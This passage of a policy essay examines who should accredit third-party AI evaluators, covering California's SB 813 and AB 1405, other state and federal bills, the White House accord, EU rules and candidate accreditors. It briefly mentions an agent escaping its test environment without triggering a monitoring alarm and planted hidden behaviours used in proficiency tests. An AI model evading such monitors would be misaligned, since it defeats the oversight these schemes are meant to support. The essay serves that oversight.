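When the agency writes the criteria, it must consider at least whether the organisation can assess risks and explain its methods, whether it has enough technical experts, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the party it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from a developer at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use. The agency must plan for suspensions for reasons such as false statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

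Much of this resembles what an accreditation body asks of a laboratory. However, the law doesn't require the agency to watch an applicant at work, test it on a shared model or limit its designation to particular kinds of test, though the agency could add all three. Without a limit on scope, an organisation designated for its work on biological risks could also assess an agent's hacking ability and still call itself an IVO. A laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 only for biological-risk tests would have to mark the hacking results as unaccredited.

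It is also unclear which evaluators the law covers. An IVO must be an AI auditor, which the law defines as someone who audits the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. But under another clause, an IVO can register without auditing legal compliance. An evaluator that only measures what models can do may therefore qualify or not, depending on how the agency reads the two clauses together.

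Once designated, an IVO has to report every year on its standards, methods and funding. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

An earlier version of the bill would have given these organisations much more power. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. Under the final law, nobody has to hire an IVO, and an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

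### Registration in California

The second law, AB 1405, applies to many more auditors but involves much less checking. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. A capability test unrelated to legal compliance would probably not require registration. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, describes the requirement too broadly, as applying to any AI audit.

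To register, an auditor pays a fee, describes its services, lists any accreditations it holds, and provides a standard procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. The agency then issues a number and publishes the information.

Suppose an auditor uses an AI grader that marks a tenth of failed attempts as successes. The auditor could call the grader accurate on the form, cite a small test of its own and receive a registration number. The statute doesn't require the agency to check the grader. If somebody reports a violation, the agency may investigate, and it may remove the auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. But a wrong result is hard to report if nobody else has tested the same model. The registry must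 state prominently that registration isn't an endorsement by the state.

The rules of conduct are stronger. An auditor can't assess its own work, and it can't assign someone to audit a former employer if that person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. People working on an audit can't seek or negotiate a job with the audited company during the audit. If the October assessment had been a covered audit, this rule would have prohibited the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic while it was under way. An earlier version of the bill also barred people who worked on an audit from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The final law dropped that rule, so they can accept a job as soon as the audit ends.

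The auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the evidence or access. This would help readers if, for example, the auditor had only three days and could use the model only through a chat window. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, but the auditor does not have to publish it.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accountants have begun to enter the field. Desai reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has partnered with a company called AIUC to offer a combined service. It pairs SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents, repeated every three months.

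### Illinois, Connecticut, Virginia and Ohio

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, in connection with their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition. Kalkar and colleagues describe the auditors only as qualified professionals.

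Developers will need auditors for Illinois in 2028, when California may have only just finished its criteria and its registry could still be a year away. An auditor can presumably work in Illinois without California's approval. An Illinois audit might later serve some purpose in California, because SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared under substantially similar requirements.

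Connecticut's pilot would let the state pick up to five expert-led organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Kalkar and colleagues cite the law as HB 5222, but accounts differ on the number. The state could use the pilot to compare evaluators by giving them all the same system, but Kalkar and colleagues describe no plan to do so.

Virginia has ordered only a study, which Kalkar and colleagues say is meant to determine whether IVOs would be feasible and useful. The Transparency Coalition expects a recommendation for a licensing law, followed by a bill in early 2027. Its staff help lawmakers with this kind of legislation, so the forecast may be optimistic. Ohio's bill would offer a voluntary licence to organisations that are independent of the AI industry and have sufficiently rigorous methods for the risks they assess.

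### Bills in Congress

Two federal proposals would create a national licence. The earlier one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft dated 2 June, with separate provisions on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and on independent verification. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the centre would license most of the organisations that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk.

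The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing and require assessments every six months. The centre is part of the same department, so one office could end up doing the work under either proposal. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bill, H.R. 9925, that is probably the same measure.

Neither proposal is law. Eleven AI bills, including one that would require outside audits, cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

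### The White House accord

Although voluntary, the accord of 29 September currently affects more of the largest developers than any of these laws does. Mascellino describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

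The outside party therefore assesses the developer's controls and doesn't necessarily test the model. For example, one control might be an alarm that is meant to go off when an agent tries to leave its test environment. An accountant could confirm that the alarm was on and that staff responded to it, but someone with experience of AI agents would be better able to find out whether an agent could leave without triggering it. The accord accepts either an auditor or an evaluator and, as Desai pointed out, doesn't define who qualifies.

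The schedule is also tight. According to Stan, the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, one month after the deadline for hiring the auditor, so some committees may well meet before their auditor has much to report. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could eventually include qualifications for assessors. The accord also says it may make sense to turn the measures into law at some point, but President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

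Anthropic's choices show how one developer selects evaluators in the meantime. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria include expertise in assessing frontier models, an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company under evaluation. These criteria are sensible and overlap with California's, but Anthropic both wrote them and decides who meets them.

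Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An outside assessor would want to know whether any of Anthropic's money goes to the people who evaluate Anthropic, and what happens to that money after an unfavourable report. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and that there is no settled system for funding them.

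### The European Union

European law has a more established way of approving assessors, but it was designed mainly for products. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, some high-risk systems need approval before sale from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check whether products meet EU requirements. These systems include certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. An organisation applying for designation can submit a certificate from the national accreditation body or, if it has none, other evidence of its competence.

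Notified bodies don't approve general-purpose models, but the Act lets the European Commission evaluate one itself or appoint experts to do so, for example if it suspects a systemic risk. The experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of every AI provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Act doesn't require them to be accredited, so the Commission has to judge their competence itself.

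## Who should accredit AI evaluators?

National accreditation bodies such as UKAS are probably the best choice, provided government AI institutes lend them experts and they begin with narrow scopes. The choice is fairly close, because each alternative does better on something important. In 2025 the British government considered accreditation for firms that check AI systems and decided it was too early.

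### What an accreditor needs

An accreditor has to understand the work it judges. An assessor who watches an evaluator test an AI agent should notice if a token limit is cutting the agent off, much as an assessor in a water laboratory should notice an undated sample bottle. The accreditor also has to be independent of developers and evaluators, because developers may prefer lenient evaluators and established evaluators may prefer rules that keep newcomers out.

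The accreditor needs secure storage and staff with security clearance, because some tests contain sensitive material. If an evaluator checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the questions and correct answers may themselves be dangerous, and an assessor can hardly judge the test without reading them.

The accreditor must also be able to suspend an evaluator, and a suspended evaluator must lose work as a result. The accreditor's decisions should be recognized abroad, since developers sell their models in many countries and might otherwise need an evaluator with a separate accreditation in each. It also has to work quickly, because leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

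The ratings in this table are rough.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Secret material | Power to suspend | Acceptance abroad | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National accreditation bodies | Weak so far | Good | Weak | Good | Good | Medium |
| Government AI institute | Good | Mixed | Good | Needs a law | Weak | Medium |
| New public or chartered body | Must hire it | Depends on design | Depends on its powers | Good, with a law | Weak at first | Slow |
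| Evaluators' own association | Good | Weak | Mixed | Over members only | Weak | Fast |
| No accreditor yet | Builds it up | Mixed | None | Over registered people only | Weak | Fast to start |

### National accreditation bodies

An accreditation body doesn't have to employ AI experts permanently. NATA already brings in experienced outsiders who understand the systems and risks being assessed, and argues that this approach would suit AI. Procedures for suspensions and appeals also already exist. The global arrangement already covers testing under ISO/IEC 17025, so other signatories could accept an AI evaluator's accreditation without a new agreement.

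These bodies have been preparing for AI work. UKAS formed a consortium on AI with the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification companies. IAF, one of the two global organisations that Global ACI replaced, later joined the consortium.

Outside assessors are hard to find because few people know how to evaluate the newest agents, and most of those who do work for a developer, a government institute or a competitor of the evaluator under assessment. The accreditation bodies' own experience is mostly with management systems. An assessor with only that background could check an evaluator's paperwork thoroughly and still miss the token limit.

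Accreditation bodies could recruit some of the expertise they need from neighbouring fields. A statistician can tell whether an evaluator has wrongly treated 500 attempts at 100 tasks as independent, and a professional security tester can tell whether the tasks resemble real break-ins. But only someone who has recently worked with the newest agents can judge whether the evaluator tried hard enough to get good results from them. An accreditation body would need a government institute's help to make that judgement and to get access to dangerous test material.

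### A government institute

Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models before release, so they know how much effort good elicitation takes. As parts of government, the two organizations can also clear people to see secret material. The accreditation bodies lack both this experience and this power. Both US federal proposals would make CAISI or its parent department responsible for licensing evaluators.

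fathomai, in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, objects that government can't keep pace with the speed and complexity of AI, and wants private experts to do the technical work under public supervision. This is a reasonable worry about legislation. It is less convincing about institutes that see new models before the public does.

The risk of political pressure is harder to dismiss. In the Federation of American Scientists memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire members of independent commissions. CAISI is an ordinary part of a government department, so it has even less protection than those commissions had. It also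 relies on developers' cooperation for early access to models, so it might hesitate to suspend an evaluator that a developer had chosen.

A law could reduce these pressures by guaranteeing access, requiring published criteria and letting evaluators appeal. The institute would still have a conflict of interest, because it is an evaluator too.

### When the accreditor also evaluates models

Suppose an institute both tests AI agents and accredits other evaluators. It reports that an agent succeeds on 60 percent of a set of cyber tasks, but an evaluator whose accreditation is due for renewal gets 75 percent from the same agent. The institute then has to decide whether the evaluator is competent, even though it missed something itself if the evaluator is right.

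This can go wrong without anyone acting in bad faith. An evaluator that expects the problem may adopt the institute's prompts and tools, and then the two scores will agree. The public would take the agreement as confirmation, although two organisations using one method can share an error. Some of the dark uncertainty that a second evaluator could have revealed would stay hidden.

The conflict would be greatest in the United States. CAISI is part of NIST, which has drafted guidance on how to run automated evaluations. NIST also grades models on data that it alone provides, through a platform described in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). If CAISI also licensed evaluators, NIST would write the guidance, hold the test data, produce its own results and decide who else may evaluate models.

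Kalkar and colleagues say that the body that approves evaluators should not conduct evaluations itself. ISO/IEC 17011 has much the same rule, so an institute that did both in one organisation would probably fail peer evaluation, and other countries would have less reason to accept its decisions.

NIST already does something similar. It calibrates instruments for customers and runs NVLAP, which accredits calibration laboratories. Other countries accept NVLAP's accreditations because NIST keeps the two activities separate. But NIST's measurements have an outside check in the key comparisons, while AI institutes have only the joint exercises, which had no pass mark.

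It would be safer to divide the work among separate organisations, as is done for laboratories. ISO publishes the standard for laboratories, UKAS accredits them, and other organisations run the proficiency tests. For AI, the national accreditation body could decide who is competent, and the government institute could run the proficiency tests, since it has the necessary models, computing power and secure premises. Standards organisations would write the requirements, drawing on the institutes' guidance. The institute should also take proficiency tests itself, run by another country's institute.

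Some conflict of interest would remain. An institute that plants a hidden behaviour in a model might choose one that its own tools find easily, which would favour evaluators with similar tools. This is less serious than letting the institute decide on accreditation, because anyone can examine the model after the round and see whether the test was fair. The main practical drawback of the split is that the three organisations would compete for the same few experts.

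### A new public or chartered body

Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and fund their work from fees that developers opt into. It would also assign auditors to audits. Ordinary accreditation doesn't do this, so a laboratory accredited by UKAS still depends on customers who can take their samples elsewhere. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare their plan to car crash tests and to the outside auditing of company accounts, which an independent board oversees.

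Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a body would approve evaluators, a step they call designation. At first the body would check only what it can already verify, such as technical expertise and quality management. It would require validated methods later, as researchers developed them. Each designation would cover a defined category of work, so approval to test AI tutors for schools would not extend to testing cyber capabilities.

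Reviewers would then examine some finished evaluations, a mixture of random cases, high-stakes ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. They could accept an evaluation, ask for corrections or find it materially deficient. An evaluator with unsupported conclusions would have to repeat the analysis or do more testing at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new assignments. This review goes further than a normal laboratory assessment. A reviewer could have people regrade a sample of attempts and discover that an AI grader had been counting failures as successes.

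But creating this body would take a long time. Congress would have to pass a law, and the body would then have to hire staff. Under APAC's rules, a new accreditation body must also operate for three years before it can apply for international recognition. A developer that released a model every two months would release about 18 in those three years.

The argument from the Supreme Court decisions also counts against a federal clearinghouse, since a president who can pressure existing agencies could do the same to a new one. Kalkar and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that the clearinghouse need not belong to the government. They cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees using expert reviewers, published criteria and formal appeals. A private body would also be exempt from government salary caps, which would help it compete with developers for staff. But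 without legal backing, it couldn't make developers use the evaluators it approved.

A new body funded by evaluators' fees would also depend heavily on each evaluator. If it accredited the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum and charged them all the same, suspending one would cost it about 8 percent of its income. ILAC's 121 signatories had accredited 114,600 laboratories, an average of about 950 each, so suspending one laboratory would cost a typical signatory only about 0.1 percent.

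Having developers pay could solve that problem if they had no say in how the money was spent. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund, run by a separately governed administrator that chooses the evaluator for each job. They compare today's arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the rating it wanted could go to another agency. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have an independent nonprofit run the fund and set the entry requirements for assessors. The opt-in fee in the clearinghouse memo is weaker because a developer that expects a bad report can decline to opt in.

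### An evaluators' own association

Evaluators could oversee themselves, since they know more about evaluation than anyone else and can act without waiting for a law. Accountants have long done this. The American accountants' association told the US government that its members must follow accepted professional standards and that it monitors whether they do (AICPA, 2025). The AI Evaluator Forum has already written a standard and could check whether its members follow it.

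A private scheme can move quickly, letting a firm advertise its status before anyone has finished checking its work. Sensiba, an audit firm, announced that it had "provisional accreditation" to audit against AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents. Provisional status means somebody has begun to watch the firm carry out an audit, and full accreditation follows when that audit is complete. NVLAP, by contrast, doesn't accredit a laboratory until the laboratory has resolved every nonconformity.

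An association would also be judging its own paying members. It might be lenient towards them, or strict towards outsiders who threaten their business. American accountants largely policed their own audits of public companies until 2002, when Congress created an outside board after the collapse of Enron.

Supporters can reply that accountants kept a large role even after that. NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, describes how private organisations still lead in writing financial standards, while regulators contribute and supervise. It calls this structure "relatively effective" and suggests similar oversight boards for AI audits. An association can probably write codes of conduct and train new evaluators well, but another body should decide which evaluators to suspend.

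### The British decision to wait

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has made the most detailed case for having no accreditor yet. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve AI assurance, which includes bias audits and risk assessments as well as tests of models.

| Option | What receives approval | Attraction | Drawback |
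|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | A person, through certification or registration | Customers can see who has suitable skills | Depends on training and qualifications that are still developing |
| Process certification | A procedure, such as a bias audit | More consistent services | Slow, costly and hard to update |
| Accreditation | A firm | Credibility, and access to foreign markets | Few standards to assess firms against |

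DSIT chose professionalisation for the near term and said the market was "not yet mature enough" for the other two options. On process certification, it cited a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the cost. DSIT also worried that certifying a procedure would suggest that experts agreed on it when they didn't. Even within professionalisation, it thought a regulated professional body might be premature.

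DSIT's case against accreditation is partly that the services vary, which would make general requirements hard to write. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because ISO/IEC 17025 already covers laboratories that have almost nothing in common by listing what each one can do in its scope. The lack of standards for particular tests is a better reason to wait. DSIT was also considering the whole British market, which it estimated at 524 companies and about 12,500 jobs, and an evaluator that runs specified cyber tasks is a much narrower case.

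In June 2026 the government announced a consortium to carry out the plan. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and the members include UKAS, the standards organisation BSI, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's metrology institute, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. In its first year the consortium is supposed to produce a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and requirements for the information assessors need. The trade association techUK leads an advisory group for industry, according to its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap* also reports that NPL and UK AISI are leading the work on measurement through an AI Centre for Measurement.

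The consortium may eventually recommend certification for individuals, and techUK's *One year on* describes plans to start with AI auditors. Another member, the Ada Lovelace Institute, had already studied the subject with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The institute's *Going pro?* (2025) makes seven recommendations for turning AI assurance into a profession. DSIT also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026.

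Meanwhile, UKAS presents its work on certifiers of AI management systems as support for the roadmap, but that work doesn't cover organisations that test models.

A register of qualified people would also have limits. It wouldn't catch faulty software like Singapore's in the 2024 pilot. A voluntary register can remove an individual, but it can't make a firm correct its old reports. The six companies in the White House accord are about to hire auditors, so not all customers can wait.

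DSIT's defenders can answer that bad accreditation is worse than none, since developers would advertise it. They can also point out that the two approaches complement each other. UKAS can't accredit evaluators without competent assessors, and a register would help it find them.

### One accreditation for each kind of test

An evaluator that is good at cyber tasks may know nothing about biology, and customers can't easily tell. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a speaker's complaint that no clear framework shows which evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas. A scope of accreditation is meant to supply this information.

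The best accreditor may also depend on the kind of test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* makes a similar argument about who should write the tests, and uses nine criteria to choose among governments, their contractors, grant-funded outsiders and AI companies. For accreditation, secrecy probably matters most. UKAS could use ordinary outside experts to assess an evaluator of AI tutors, but it would need government-cleared assessors for an evaluator whose tests concern biological weapons.

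Very narrow categories would also cause problems. If only two evaluators test models for biological risks, the natural choice of assessor for one would work for the other, and a proficiency test would have only two participants. It would make sense to start with a few broad categories and divide them as the field grows.

### Small evaluators and poorer countries

If accreditation cost a hypothetical $50,000 a year in fees and staff time, it would take 1 percent of the income of a $5 million organisation, but 10 percent of the income of a three-person consultancy earning $500,000. Kalkar and colleagues suggest lighter paperwork for small evaluators, such as written protocols and declarations of interest in place of a compliance department. A small specialist could also work under a larger organisation that takes responsibility for the whole evaluation. But accreditors shouldn't relax the requirements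 on accuracy, because an error does as much harm in a small evaluator's report as in a large one's.

Desai raises a related problem for small developers. If an assessment costs too much, they will go without one.

The barriers are higher in poorer countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that all ran on temporary resources, such as research grants or free computing credits from the companies whose services they used. Kenya's AI institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no computing power of its own. It would be excluded if an accreditor required evaluators to run the models themselves, but dropping that requirement might lead to the accreditation of organisations that can't repeat their own tests.

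This matters for accuracy as well as fairness. In the international exercise on agents, AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice the graders' errors are often in countries where an evaluator would struggle to get accredited.

A narrow scope would help here too. An accreditation body could accredit an institute for writing tasks and grading answers in Kiswahili, while another organisation runs the models. Some evaluations need little computing. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of grant-funded processing on advanced chips for one study. For larger evaluations, shared computing with guaranteed access for several years would help more than another round of short-term credits.

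### A small circle of experts

Whichever organisation becomes the accreditor will probably draw on the same few dozen people. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophes caused by AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology makes a broader argument, repeated by Kalkar and colleagues, that the field could become a "monoculture" because evaluators and developers' staff share friends and professional networks and think alike about the risks.

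Shared beliefs don't make a measurement wrong, and people who worry about catastrophe may search harder for dangerous abilities. But shared beliefs become a problem when the people who hold them also decide which evaluators are competent. If every assessor thinks the main danger is an agent escaping human control, an evaluator that studies bias in hiring software may have to meet requirements irrelevant to its work or satisfy assessors who don't understand its methods.

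The critics have interests of their own. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to pay more attention to everyday harms, and two of them organise a project that develops methods for this. In Britain, the consortium's rules could favour industry, since techUK represents many of the companies that assessors would check.

Financial ties are fairly easy to disclose, but nobody has a good way to measure an ideological conflict of interest, as Kalkar and colleagues admit. An accreditor can still limit the effect of such conflicts by publishing its criteria, recruiting assessors from outside AI and giving rejected applicants a proper appeal. It should also give substantial weight to proficiency tests with known answers, because assessors' beliefs about AI don't affect whether an evaluator finds the planted behaviour.
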